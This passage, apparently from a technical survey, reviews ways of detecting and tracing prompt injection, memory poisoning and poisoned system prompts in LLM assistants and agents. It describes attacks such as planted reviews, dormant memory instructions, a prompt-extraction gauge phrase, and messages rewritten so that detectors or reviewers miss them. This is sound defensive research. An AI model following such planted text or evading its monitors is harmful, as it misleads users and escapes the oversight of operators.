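is high when attention is spread evenly and low when a few documents get most of it. Five equal shares give an entropy of 1.61. If two planted documents got 40% each and the other three split the rest, it would be 1.27. In the experiments, entropy was significantly lower in the poisoned cases, a pattern the researchers call attention collapse.

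Their detector, D-SCAN, combines several such measures in a linear classifier. Its AUROC on three sets of questions was 0.93, 0.83 and 0.91 with ten generated answers, and 0.87, 0.80 and 0.88 with one. It still performed well when the planted documents failed to change the answer, though it did better when they succeeded.

The questions in these tests require evidence from several documents, so a healthy model should spread its attention across them. But a shopper who asks how long delivery takes needs only the delivery policy, and attention might collapse onto that page even in a clean session. So the store would have to calibrate the detector on the kinds of questions its own shoppers ask.

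### Measuring the reaction to a fixed sentence

Standard serving software rarely gives access to attention weights or activations. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) developed LeakGauge, a method that needs only token probabilities to detect attempts to extract a hidden system prompt or private documents.

LeakGauge adds a fixed sentence, or gauge, to the end of the input, such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt". The model doesn't write this sentence. The software only records how probable the model finds each of its tokens:

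*ℓ*<sub>t</sub> = ln *P*(*z*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>t−1</sub>),

where *x* is the input and *z*<sub>t</sub> is token *t* of the gauge. These probabilities tend to follow a different pattern after an attack than after an ordinary question, and a very small neural network learns to distinguish the two. Because the gauge comes last, the software can discard it and reuse its computations for *x* to write the real answer. In one test, the check added about 10 milliseconds per request.

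The detector's AUROC was at least 0.94 on eleven open models, even when both the attack and the protected text were new to it. Replacing the gauge with a sentence about planning a weekend trip lowered the AUROC by 0.178 on average in the hardest system-prompt test, so the gauge's meaning matters. Zhang and colleagues also shifted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B in a direction associated with leaking. This generally raised both the detector's score and the amount of protected text the model disclosed, which links the probabilities to the model's internal state.

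However, the harmless inputs in the system-prompt tests were ordinary factual questions. Some of the attacks asked the model to translate the earlier messages or return them as a Python list, and an innocent user might make a similar request about her own messages. The detector's high scores for distinguishing attacks from factual questions don't show how often it would wrongly flag requests like hers.

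In a preliminary test on BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injection attacks, the gauge "I will obey the instruction embedded in the document instead of the user" reached an AUROC of 0.971. This gauge explicitly mentions an instruction, so it would probably be less sensitive to a review that only makes a false claim.

### Probes for planted memories

In their study of false memories, Pulipaka and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish ordinary documents from those designed to plant a memory. The best single-layer probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99 AUROC on six open models, and as few as 125 training documents were enough to exceed 0.95. Such a probe could block a document before the assistant saves anything.

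With a simple shared coordinate system, a probe trained on one model performed near chance on another, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.54. Rotating one model's activations to line up with the other's raised the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.85 for nearly all pairs, close to the 0.77 to 0.88 of probes trained on the target model. An operator who changes models should therefore expect to retrain the probe or at least realign the activations.

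Successful attacks received more attention than failed ones on every vulnerable model. But GPT-OSS-20B also attended to the planted text without ever saving the false memory, so attention alone doesn't show that an attack has worked.

If the probe's training and test documents both contained the study's single attack template, the probe could score well by recognising that template. It might then miss a differently worded attack, or flag a harmless document that resembled the template.

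### Clean twins and look-alikes

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested whether probes take such shortcuts. They collected about 23,000 agent runs for each of six open models on AgentDojo, the benchmark that the re-execution studies used.

When probes are evaluated, the positive examples are usually moments when the agent has just read injected text, and the negative examples are other moments in the same attacked runs. So the two groups also differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on just seven numbers describing position and length, without any data from inside the model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for standard probes. A high score in this evaluation is therefore weak evidence that a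 probe detects injections.

They then compared each attack with other versions of the same moment. The clean twin comes from a run of the same task without the injection. The look-alike keeps the attack's formatting, including its address to the agent and the user's signature, but contains a harmless notice, such as that a meeting has moved to Friday. A third version contains a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as to bring a laptop to a workshop. The researchers also stripped the formatting from the attacks, leaving only the attacker's request.

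The table shows the percentage of cases that the probes flagged at the default threshold, as the median over the six models. The matched probes also had clean twins and look-alikes among their training examples. "New" means that neither kind of probe had trained on the application.

| Version | Should be flagged | Standard probe, familiar / new application | Matched probe, familiar / new application |
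|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without formatting | yes | 98 / 95 | 96 / 58 |
| Clean twin | no | 80 / 70 | 17 / 6 |
| Harmless look-alike | no | 98 / 94 | 11 / 10 |
| Harmless instruction | no | 90 / 82 | 33 / 15 |

The standard probes learned something about the injection, since they ranked attacks above their clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications. But at the default threshold they flagged most of the harmless cases. Matched training removed most of these false alarms, though the probes then missed many unformatted attacks in new applications. The probes needed both clean twins, which mainly corrected for position, and look-alikes, which mainly corrected for formatting.

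A better threshold also helps. Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs from the training applications. In familiar applications, the standard probe then caught 79% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the matched probe caught 95%. Most of the matched probe's gain came from a different fitting method, since a probe fitted that way caught 91% even with the standard data. In new applications, with the threshold set on normal traffic from those applications, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the matched probe caught 74%.

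A simple text filter that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output caught 87% of the successful attacks when it was trained on the matched data and its threshold was set on the new application's traffic. An operator should therefore try one before going to the trouble of reading activations. However, the filter was worse at ranking unformatted attacks above their clean twins. When the researchers kept the threshold from the training applications, the filter caught only 38%, compared with 82% for the matched probe.

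Kale and Vishwanath didn't test TaskTracker, and their result doesn't apply to it directly because TaskTracker's two readings come from the same conversation and its clean and poisoned examples don't come from different stages of an agent's run. Abdelnabi and colleagues included longer clean documents to check for the effect of length, and in another test they used harmless text that mentioned the same questions as the attacks. The probe for Phi-3 3.8B still reached 0.997. They didn't report a test with harmless notices in an attack's exact formatting, and the high distances for chat transcripts suggest that such text could cause false alarms.

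### Presence or compliance

Even a probe that responds only to injections may not show whether the model will follow them. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) adapted five published methods to the same prompts and tested them on two open models. Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs. The table gives separate AUROCs for distinguishing successful attacks and failed attacks from harmless inputs.

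| Method | What it measures | Qwen3.6-35B, succeeded / failed | Gemma-4-26B, succeeded / failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Loss of attention to the user's task | 0.949 / 0.691 | 0.887 / 0.636 |
| Role probe | Internal resemblance to a system instruction | 0.822 / 0.631 | 0.802 / 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | Whether the agent has just read an injection | 0.873 / 0.812 | 0.855 / 0.615 |
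| PIShield | Whether the prompt contains an injection | 0.637 / 0.898 | 0.821 / 0.980 |
| J-lens | Concepts the model could put into words | 0.753 / 0.850 | 0.519 / 0.788 |

The first three methods were better at detecting successful attacks on both models, and the last two were better at detecting failed ones. PIShield had the highest overall AUROC on Gemma, but a store that wanted to stop harmful answers would have done better with Attention Tracker.

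The two groups of attacks also differed in their wording. Gupta and Tembey had replaced some failed attacks with rewritten versions that worked, 53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma. The rewritten attacks make up about 41% of the successes on Gemma, so a method may have responded partly to their style. But the same pattern appeared on Qwen, where they make up only about 7% of the successes, so rewriting is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

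A model can also recognise an attack without resisting it. Gupta and Tembey cite an earlier study of Qwen3-8B that examined 634 turns in which a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

BASIS, the defence that Qin and colleagues proposed alongside their criticism of known-answer tests, predicts presence and compliance separately. For each attention head, a small unit that computes its own attention weights, it calculates

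*ρ* = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to data).

If a head gives 0.30 of its attention to the operator's instructions, 0.10 to the untrusted data, and the rest to formatting tokens, *ρ* is 0.75. If an injection changes the first two figures to 0.12 and 0.28, *ρ* falls to 0.30. One probe uses the ratios from all heads to predict whether an injection is present, and another uses them to predict whether the model will follow it. BASIS refuses the request only if both predictions are positive. Qin and colleagues report near-perfect detection of injections and far fewer refusals of requests that the model would have handled correctly.

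If only the first of the two predictions is positive, the boot store could have someone inspect the review while letting the assistant answer. This would help in cases like session P5, where comparing answers gives little warning.

### When to use activations

A store that calls a commercial model through an ordinary interface can't read its activations, so comparing behaviour is the more practical choice. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest running the same text through a smaller open model and reading that model's activations instead. This might show that a document contains an injection, but it is a poor way to predict whether the commercial model would follow the injection.

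An operator with full access should prefer a probe on the model's activations when it has to screen large amounts of text for hidden instructions, or wants to find them before they affect an answer. The operator needs labelled attacks to train the probe, and clean twins and look-alikes from its own application to test it. Comparing behaviour needs only clean sessions for calibration, which is an advantage when the attack is of a new kind. Comparing behaviour is also the better choice when the store wants to know whether a false claim has changed a recommendation. Kale and Vishwanath count text as an injection only if it asks the agent to do something other than what the user requested, so their results don't show that a probe would detect the lie about Alder's seams.

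The two methods can also work in sequence, with behavioural comparison used only on the outputs the probe flags. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that if 1% of tool outputs carry an attack, a matched probe in a familiar application would flag about 21,000 of every million outputs. At the earlier estimate of $1.40 per behavioural comparison, checking those would cost about $29,000, compared with $1.4 million for checking all million. The probe would miss about 5% of the attacks that fool the agent, and probably more if attackers knew about it, because they can optimise their text to make the activations look harmless.

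## Tracing the source and cleaning the session

An alarm means something in the shopper's session has probably changed the assistant's behaviour, but it doesn't show which text caused the change. Deleting the whole session would destroy the evidence, and a rule the assistant had already saved to memory would carry over to the next session.

### After an alarm

The store can limit the damage and keep the evidence by working in this order:

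1. Stop actions with side effects. Hold orders, emails and writes to memory.
2. Preserve the record. Save the exact text the model received after the chat template ran, the memory store, the tool outputs, the model version and its settings. A seller can edit or delete a review later.
3. Find the passage responsible.
4. Remove it together with everything derived from it, such as the assistant's replies, summaries, saved notes and messages to other agents.
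5. Rerun the comparison.
6. If the divergence remains, start again from verified state, meaning a trusted copy of the system prompt, the original chat template, the shopper's own messages and a backup of the memory from before the suspect text arrived.

The fourth step is easy to do badly. Suppose the planted review led the assistant to remark in turn 3 that Alder leaks, and later to save a note that the shopper prefers Birch. The probability of recommending Birch might then fall in stages (the figures are invented, and the clean reference gives 0.05):

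| Removed from the session | Probability of recommending Birch |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| The review | 0.70 |
| The review and the remark | 0.35 |
| The review, the remark and the saved note | 0.06 |

It is often unclear which replies draw on a passage, so a conservative store can treat everything the model wrote after the passage arrived as derived from it. CausalArmor similarly deletes the agent's reasoning after the flagged passage, while AgentSentry cleans the passage and lets the agent continue.

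If the store cleans the session by deleting exactly the text that the reference lacks, the two contexts become identical, so a rerun will show no divergence even if both still contain poison. The store should check the cleaned session against a different reference, for example one made by running the shopper's messages again with reviews from verified buyers only. It should also ask several questions about boots, because planted text that acts only under certain conditions may not affect the question that raised the alarm.

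### Scoring passages by random removal

Removing text and measuring the effect is a more reliable way to find the passage than asking the model which text it relied on. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) found that planted instructions can make a model cite the wrong texts. Asking is quicker, though, because removing one sentence at a time takes a model call for every sentence.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, needed far fewer calls. Their method works as follows:

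1. Split the context into passages, usually sentences, and choose the answer to explain.
2. Remove a random set of passages, each with a probability of one half, and record how probable the original answer now is.
3. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a simple model that predicts the probability from which passages were present.

Let *v*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if passage *i* is present and 0 if it isn't, and let *f*(*v*) be the probability of the original answer. The fitted model is

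ln[*f*(*v*) / (1 − *f*(*v*))] ≈ *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>d</sub>*v*<sub>d</sub>.

The weight *w*<sub>i</sub> is the score of passage *i*. The left side can take any value, which suits a linear model better than a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most weights to zero. It needs few calls because an answer usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

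In the poisoning test, ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. One small test set had 20 handwritten attacks, and another had 22 computer-optimised ones, the only successes among 1,000 attempts. Every context in these two sets contained an attack, so the result gives no false-positive rate. ContextCite will also rank some sentence first in a clean session, so it is suited to tracing the source after an alarm rather than detecting the poisoning.

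In one failure, an article described a Japanese pool player, and the injected instruction told the model to mention 10-ball, a form of pool. Most of the answer still came from the article, so the injection ranked in the top three but not first. The method can also score a single statement instead of the whole reply, and a store would do better to trace the words "I recommend Birch". In another failure, the highest-scoring sentence was a true one from the article, about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused to summarise that article even without the attack. A high score identifies influential text, but someone still has to judge whether that text is malicious.

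ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed answer, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. The store could estimate it by counting recommendations. With 20 replies for each of 32 removals, the 640 replies would cost about $22 at the earlier price of 3.5 cents each, which is affordable for an investigation.

### Two passages that hide each other

Suppose Birch's seller has planted two reviews, each of which says that Alder's seams leak. The probabilities are again invented.

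| Planted reviews in the context | Probability of recommending Birch |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| Only the first | 0.88 |
| Only the second | 0.86 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Removing the first review lowers the probability by 0.04, and removing the second lowers it by 0.02. Leave-one-out attribution would therefore identify neither as a source, although together they raise the probability by 0.85. Either review alone is enough to mislead the assistant, so removing only one makes hardly any difference.

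The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, avoids this by averaging a passage's effect over every order in which the passages could enter the context. The first review adds 0.83 if it enters before the second and 0.04 if it enters after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.435. The second review's value is 0.415. The two values add up to 0.85, the whole effect of the two reviews.

ContextCite would also give both reviews high scores, because about a quarter of its random removals take out both. This works less well as the seller adds copies. If there are ten reviews and any one of them is enough, only one removal in 1,024 would take out all ten. A run of 32 removals would therefore almost certainly leave at least one copy in place every time, and no copy would get a high score. The store can address this by removing reviews in groups, such as all those that mention leaks or all those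 from new accounts.

Passages can also be harmful only in combination. One review might say that boots with blue soles leak, and another that Alder has blue soles. *MemPoison* (Gao, 2026) describes memory records that look harmless when they enter the store but do damage when the system retrieves them together. Removing either review would restore the right answer, so leave-one-out attribution would identify both. But deleting only one would leave the other in the store, where it could do harm again in combination with a new record.

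### Long contexts

With hundreds of texts, even estimating Shapley values takes many model calls, so TracLLM narrows the search first. To find the *K* most influential texts, it divides the context into 2*K* groups, scores each group, keeps the best *K*, splits each in half, and repeats until every group holds one text. With 200 texts and *K* = 5, it starts with ten groups of 20 and scores at most 60 groups in six rounds. Scoring each group may take several model calls.

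TracLLM also changes how the scores are combined, because a text's contribution depends on what else is in the context. For example, "Alice is taller than Bob" helps a model conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie only if the context also says that Bob is taller than Charlie. Averaging over all combinations dilutes such contributions, so TracLLM averages only the largest, for instance the top 20%. In the example of the two reviews, it would keep the 0.83 and discard the 0.04.

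Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on 13 attacks and six models. On one set of questions, it found 89% of the texts planted by PoisonedRAG, an attack that steers answers by placing a few documents among those the system retrieves. Google's AI search summaries once recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza, and TracLLM traced that advice to a joke on Reddit.

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is a later, faster method from the same researchers, built for agents. It runs the context and the agent's proposed action through a model once and measures the attention from the action's tokens to each earlier token. It then slides a short window over the context to find where attention is highest, keeps the text around that spot, and repeats the search for several more spots. A second model uses written rules to judge whether these excerpts contain an injected instruction. If the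 agent's own model is closed, an open model can supply the attention weights.

On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 22% to 1% for one kind of attack and to zero for another, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. The shorter excerpts helped more on long documents. When the task was to summarise government reports, simple injected commands succeeded in 86% of cases without a defence and 6% with AgentWatcher. The rate stayed at 86% with PromptGuard, a classifier that doesn't first narrow the text to excerpts.

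Attention is less reliable than removal, though. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that attention scores identified influential sentences nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. AgentWatcher's rules define an injection as text that tries to instruct the agent. The excerpts might well include the false review about Alder's seams, but the second model would find no instruction in it. An investigator reading the same excerpts could at least check the claim.

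### Rules that outlive their source

Deleting the planted review, or the email or web page that carried an attack, doesn't delete what the assistant saved from it. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a single crafted email plants an instruction in an agent's long-term memory. The instruction stays dormant until the user discusses a sensitive topic, and by then the user may have deleted the email long ago.

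A memory audit should start from the time of the attack rather than its wording, since later sessions can reword or copy an entry. An auditor can list every entry written after the suspect text arrived, then every entry written in a session that retrieved one of those, and so on. This requires a record of when each entry was written, in which session and from what source.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested a simple form of such a record. Their software labels outside documents as external when it stores them and keeps the label in the database. When it retrieves a labelled document in a later session, it removes any instructions about which data to include. This blocked 107 of 110 attacks. An earlier defence that kept its labels only until the session ended lost them in 101 of the 110 cases, and all 101 attacks succeeded. But if an agent summarises an external document and saves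 the summary, the new software labels the summary as internal. To prevent this, it would have to pass the external label on to everything the agent derives from the document.

### Blaming the model

An operator who doesn't think of memory may try to repair the wrong thing. Ahad and colleagues call this the Misattribution Gap. In their example, a company's AI-written board reports contain customer numbers that its privacy rules forbid. The company blames the model and retrains it, but the cause is a document in the agents' shared memory that looks like company policy and contains an instruction to include the numbers. Retraining leaves the document in place, so the problem returns.

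They built such a system with three agents and a memory of 90 genuine documents, and wrote 70 false policies for finance and health care. They then took the logs of 64 failures, all caused by a false policy, and applied three existing methods for finding the cause of an agent's mistake. The first method attributed all 64 failures to the model. The second attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory. The third classified every case as ambiguous.

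The paper's abstract reports only the worst of these results, as if it applied to attribution in general. The experiment didn't involve any operators, so the claim that they would retrain the model is a plausible guess. The paper's field evidence is 31 organisations that it says are caught in this loop, but its introduction describes them as companies that Microsoft found poisoning the memories of AI assistants.

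Ahad and colleagues also argue that no audit of the model can settle the question, because a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce exactly the same logs as a sound model with a poisoned one. This is true of the logs. It isn't true of experiments, since an auditor can run the model with an empty or verified memory and see whether the fault persists. Their own test depends on this. It works as follows:

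1. Run the system several times with its full memory and take a majority vote on whether the harm occurs. If it doesn't, stop, because there is nothing to explain.
2. Sort the memory entries by how often the system retrieves them.
3. Remove the first entry, run the system several times again, and take another vote.
4. If the harm has gone, name that entry as the cause. Otherwise, put it back and try the next one.

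The harm reappeared in 24 of 25 attacks, and the test identified the right entry in 21 of those 24. It raised no false alarms in 14 harmless cases, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 19%. In the three misses, the agents kept including patient identifiers after the false policy was gone. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to one model's tendency to infer such identifiers from the clinical vocabulary in its saved reports. The system saves all its reports to the shared memory, so some of them may also have carried the false policy's effect forward. Rerunning the system without those reports would have helped to separate the two explanations.

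The test removes one entry at a time, so it would also miss two false policies if either alone were enough to cause the behaviour. The paper acknowledges that detecting a distributed attack would require testing combinations of entries, whose number doubles with each entry added to the store.

### Signs in the agent's log

An agent's trajectory, the ordered record of its steps, can help determine which entries in the memory store to test first. A poisoned entry can make an agent send data to an attacker only after the agent has read it. If the agent has to call a tool to read its memory, the trajectory will contain a memory lookup followed by an outgoing message. This pattern won't appear in products that add memories to the context automatically, because the agent makes no such call.

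Many harmless trajectories look the same. For example, an assistant may look up a customer's address before emailing a receipt. If one message in 100 is part of an attack, a rule that flags all of those messages and a quarter of the harmless ones would be right in only about 4% of its alarms. The sequence is useful for choosing which sessions to investigate, but it can't show that any of them is poisoned.

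The retrieval log may contain a more specific sign of poisoning. In the system that Ahad and colleagues built, three agents search the memory for different things, and a false policy does the most harm if it turns up for all of them. They gave each document a score that rises with the number of dissimilar searches that return it. The false policies scored between 1.48 and 1.54, and the harmless documents scored zero. None of 25 evasion attempts got below the threshold while keeping the attack effective. A seller could still plant a separate narrow entry for each agent, and in a real shop an honest returns policy might turn up in nearly every search and score high too.

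Timing can narrow the search further. In the poisoned systems, the share of outputs free of forbidden identifiers fell to 19% of its initial level by the fifth session and was still at that level at the twentieth. It didn't fall in systems with a clean memory. If complaints about Birch begin abruptly and then continue at a steady rate, the store should first check entries saved shortly before the complaints began.

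### Evidence spread over several sessions

Sometimes no single session contains enough evidence to reveal an attack. For example, a user might ask an agent which data sources it can reach, then have it read a configuration file in another session, and in later ones have it summarise the file, encode the summary and send it to an outside address. Each request could be ordinary work. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduces CSTM-Bench, a benchmark for detecting such attacks. The user is the attacker in many of its cases, but an investigator who suspects a poisoned memory also has to connect events from different sessions.

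The benchmark has two splits, each with 26 attacks and 28 harmless cases. Half of the harmless cases are ordinary work, and the other half resemble attacks, for example a long series of routine approvals. In the dilution split, harmless sessions surround the attack, but at least one session in every attack looks suspicious on its own. For the cross-session split, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the users' messages in the suspicious sessions to make them look like authorised work, keeping details such as web addresses and file paths unchanged. It had up to six attempts at each session and succeeded with 90 of 113. In 12 of the 26 attacks, no session then looked suspicious on its own. (The paper's text sometimes gives 14, but its results tables give 12.)

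Azarafrooz compared three ways of presenting the messages to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The single-session judge reads one session at a time. The full-log reader gets all the messages in order. The third reader gets only a buffer of up to 50 entries, which a separate program selects for being unusual.

| Reader | Attacks found, dilution | Attacks found, cross-session | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-like work |
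|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-session judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full-log reader | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Buffer of 50 entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The judge was bound to do worse on the cross-session split, because the rewriting continued until the judge passed a session or the attempts ran out. The full-log reader's decline is more surprising, since it had all the sessions and the details that connected them. It found 5 of the 12 attacks that the judge no longer detected, but missed 6 that the judge still caught. Azarafrooz attributes this to a few suspicious messages having less influence among many that look authorised. The longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window, so lack of space doesn't explain the result.

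Together, the judge and the full-log reader would find 19 attacks, as many as the buffer alone, but they would raise at least 9 false alarms on the 14 attack-like cases, compared with the buffer's 3. The ranking of the readers is uncertain because the cases are few and all synthetic. The judge, the readers and the rewriter were also all one company's models, so the rewritten messages might not deceive another company's model as effectively.

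An attacker can also try to mislead whoever investigates. In some of the benchmark's attacks, the attacker uses a final session to tell the reviewer that the earlier ones were part of an authorised security drill and to ask for the alert to be withdrawn. A model that reads the log takes this message into its context and may follow it. Azarafrooz counts the attack as missed if the reader drops the alert. A store that finds such a message should keep the alert open and ask the person who supposedly authorised the drill whether they did, through a channel that the assistant can't write to.

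## Testing detectors against system-prompt attacks

A store will go back to its trusted system prompt only if it suspects the current one. Comparing contexts may not raise that suspicion, because most comparisons use the same system prompt on both sides, so its effect largely cancels out. No published study appears to have tested a comparison detector on a system prompt poisoned to change what an assistant recommends or claims. The closest is Chen and colleagues' audit of companies that pad their answers. It could detect a hidden instruction in the provider's prompt, but only if the instruction made answers longer. Any estimate of how well comparison detectors would work against these attacks therefore has to come from tests of other defences and from the experiments that measured the attacks.

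### Defences tested so far

Some of the research on poisoned prompts, altered chat templates and hidden sales goals also tests defences. *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a user gets the model to violate a legitimate system prompt.

| Study | What was wrong | What the defence examined | Compared contexts? | Result |
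|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and Le | System prompt with wrong answers to chosen questions | Text of the prompt | No | Each of four filters flagged under 7% |
| Fogel and colleagues | Altered chat template | The model file | No | Hugging Face's scans raised no warning |
| Jiang and colleagues | Hidden sales goal in the system prompt | The conversation | Only to label the data | AUROC of 0.53 to 0.61 for tracing a push to a hidden goal |
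| Ma and colleagues | User overrides the system prompt | Activations of the finished reply | No | 2.7% to 35.1% false positives when catching 95% of violations |

*System Prompt Poisoning* found in experiments that the attack still worked when users prompted the model to reason step by step, so users can't rely on careful prompting as a defence.

Pham and Le tried four filters: GPT-5 as a judge, a grammar check, Meta's Llama Guard and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. GPT-5 caught about 81% of the prompts from an older attack that adds gibberish, so it could recognise strange text but not a fluent prompt with a false answer in it. The 7% detection rate is better than chance only if the same filters flag a smaller share of clean prompts. Pham and Le argue that strict filters would flag many clean prompts, because genuine system prompts also contain typos.

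They also had GPT-4o mini rewrite the poisoned prompts before use. Correcting typos hardly weakened the attack on DeepSeek-7B, where the overlap with the attacker's answer fell from 58.9 to 55.8. Fully paraphrasing the prompts weakened the attack more on Qwen2.5-7B. On questions with two options, the overlap fell from 73.0 to 64.3, still well above the 41.5 that a hand-written prompt achieved. When the model answered freely, the overlap fell from 62.2 to 58.4, about the level of the hand-written prompt, so paraphrasing removed roughly all of the gain from optimisation. But paraphrasing also cut the score on ordinary free-form questions from 41.6 to 22.8, which few operators would accept.

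None of these defences involved asking the model the same question under a trusted prompt. But Pham and Le measured their attack in a similar way, and the optimised prompt cut GPT-4o mini's score on the target questions by nearly half compared with a hand-written one. A defender who compares answers under the suspect prompt and a trusted one should therefore see a large gap if they ask about a subject the attack targets.

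The altered chat templates also got past every injection defence that Fogel and colleagues tried from two agent benchmarks. A filter on the application's messages doesn't check the text that the template adds afterwards. To detect the attack by comparison, a defender would need to run questions containing the trigger phrase through both the original template and the altered one. At the accuracies that the researchers measured, the defender could expect about 18 right answers out of 20 with the original template and 3 with the altered one. Reading the templates is also fairly practical. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in the format that Fogel and colleagues attacked, but these contained only 3,130 distinct templates.

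Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that read a customer's message and the assistant's reply. The best one separated replies that exploited the customer's troubles from ordinary sales talk with 83.0% accuracy, while general models not trained for the task reached at most 62%. Detecting whether the operator was behind a push was harder. The detectors had an AUROC of 0.949 when the goals were openly stated and the models were familiar. With hidden goals, this fell to 0.612 on the same models and 0.533 on closed models that were new to the detector. Two people who read 50 of the replies with hidden goals classified 56% and 66% correctly, so there were no obvious signs that the detectors had missed.

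Training on several styles of instruction, including hidden goals, raised the figure for closed models from 0.533 to 0.843. But an auditor may not have examples of the style an attacker uses. Detectors trained on openly stated goals and two ways of hiding goals reached 0.817 on a third way of hiding them that was left out of training, compared with 0.955 after training on that third way.

The researchers knew which replies came from a hidden goal because they had run each model with and without one. Anyone who can do the same can compare push rates across many replies instead of judging each reply separately. The nine open models had average push rates of 13.9% without a goal and 26.2% with a hidden one. If the replies were independent, detecting that difference 80% of the time with a 1% false-positive rate would take about 210 replies with each prompt and cost about $15, at 3.5 cents per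 reply. Detecting an openly stated goal would take about 27 replies with each prompt. Nobody appears to have used this test as a detector, and only the operator or the hosting platform could run it.

Ma and colleagues' detector, ELCD, feeds a small network the model's activations at the last token of a finished reply, along with their average over the whole reply. The network outputs a score that should be higher when the reply breaks the system prompt. With the threshold set to catch 95% of violations, ELCD flagged 2.67% of compliant replies on Mistral-7B and 35.11% on Phi-3. These rates rose to 16.59% and 45.00% on unfamiliar kinds of conflict. In the same comparison, the known-answer test flagged about 90% of compliant replies on Mistral-7B for both familiar and unfamiliar conflicts.

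The study used rules that a program can check, such as replying in JSON or staying under a word limit, and a program supplied the labels. A store with rules like these could run that program instead of ELCD. ELCD is also unsuited to detecting a poisoned system prompt, because it judges replies by whether they follow the system prompt. If the prompt tells the assistant to recommend Birch, a reply that recommends Birch complies and should get a low score. ELCD would be more likely to flag a reply that ignored that instruction.

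### A high AUROC with almost no detection

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen injection detectors and two general models used as judges on the text that agents receive from tools. All seventeen only read text, and none of the attacks were in system prompts, but the study exposes a scoring problem that affects any detector.

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | Attacks caught at the default threshold | False positives at the default threshold |
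|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.82 | 0.5% | 58.6% | 20.0% |
| PIGuard | 0.83 | 2.1% | 73.1% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.90 | 57.4% | 77.5% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 0.93 | 55.3% | 87.0% | 11.8% |

The test had 585 clean outputs and 432 attacked ones, so a false-positive rate of 1% allows five false alarms. Within that limit, ProtectAI v2 caught 2 of the 432 attacked outputs and the Qwen judge caught 248, although their AUROCs differ by only 0.08.

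AUROC is the average detection rate over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%. A store that can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most 1% uses only the first hundredth of that range, which contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC, so the rest of the score comes from thresholds the store would never choose.

A store that chooses between detectors by AUROC may pick the one that catches fewer attacks at a low false-positive rate. Suppose that with hypothetical detector A, 15% of clean sessions score above every poisoned one, and the other 85% score below every poisoned one. Its AUROC is 0.85, but at 1% false positives it catches nothing, because any threshold low enough to flag a poisoned session also flags at least 15% of clean ones. With hypothetical detector B, half of the poisoned sessions score above every clean one, and the other half are indistinguishable from clean sessions. Its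 AUROC is 0.75, but at 1% false positives it catches just over half of the attacks.

Something similar happened in Liu's tests when a small detector called Sheltron received the user's request along with the tool output. Its AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but the share of attacks it caught at 1% false positives fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. (Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the model may simply not have been trained for it.)

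A detector can also score well on the area under the precision–recall curve, another common summary, and still raise many false alarms. ELCD scored 0.995 on Phi-3 but flagged more than a third of compliant replies when its threshold was set to catch 95% of violations.

To calculate detection rates at 1% false positives, Liu set each threshold on the same clean outputs used to measure the false positives. This makes every detector look better than it would in practice, where a store has to choose its threshold in advance. A few clean outputs with high scores can also make the estimate very uncertain. They did so for the Llama judge, whose 95% interval runs from 26.6% to 75.2%, so the table doesn't show that the Qwen judge is better.

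For an agent, the number of blocked tasks is more informative than the number of flagged texts. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the clean outputs in ordinary AgentDojo tasks. A task often needs several outputs, and one flagged output stops the whole task, so the detector would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks.

### Detectors that learn the wrong cue

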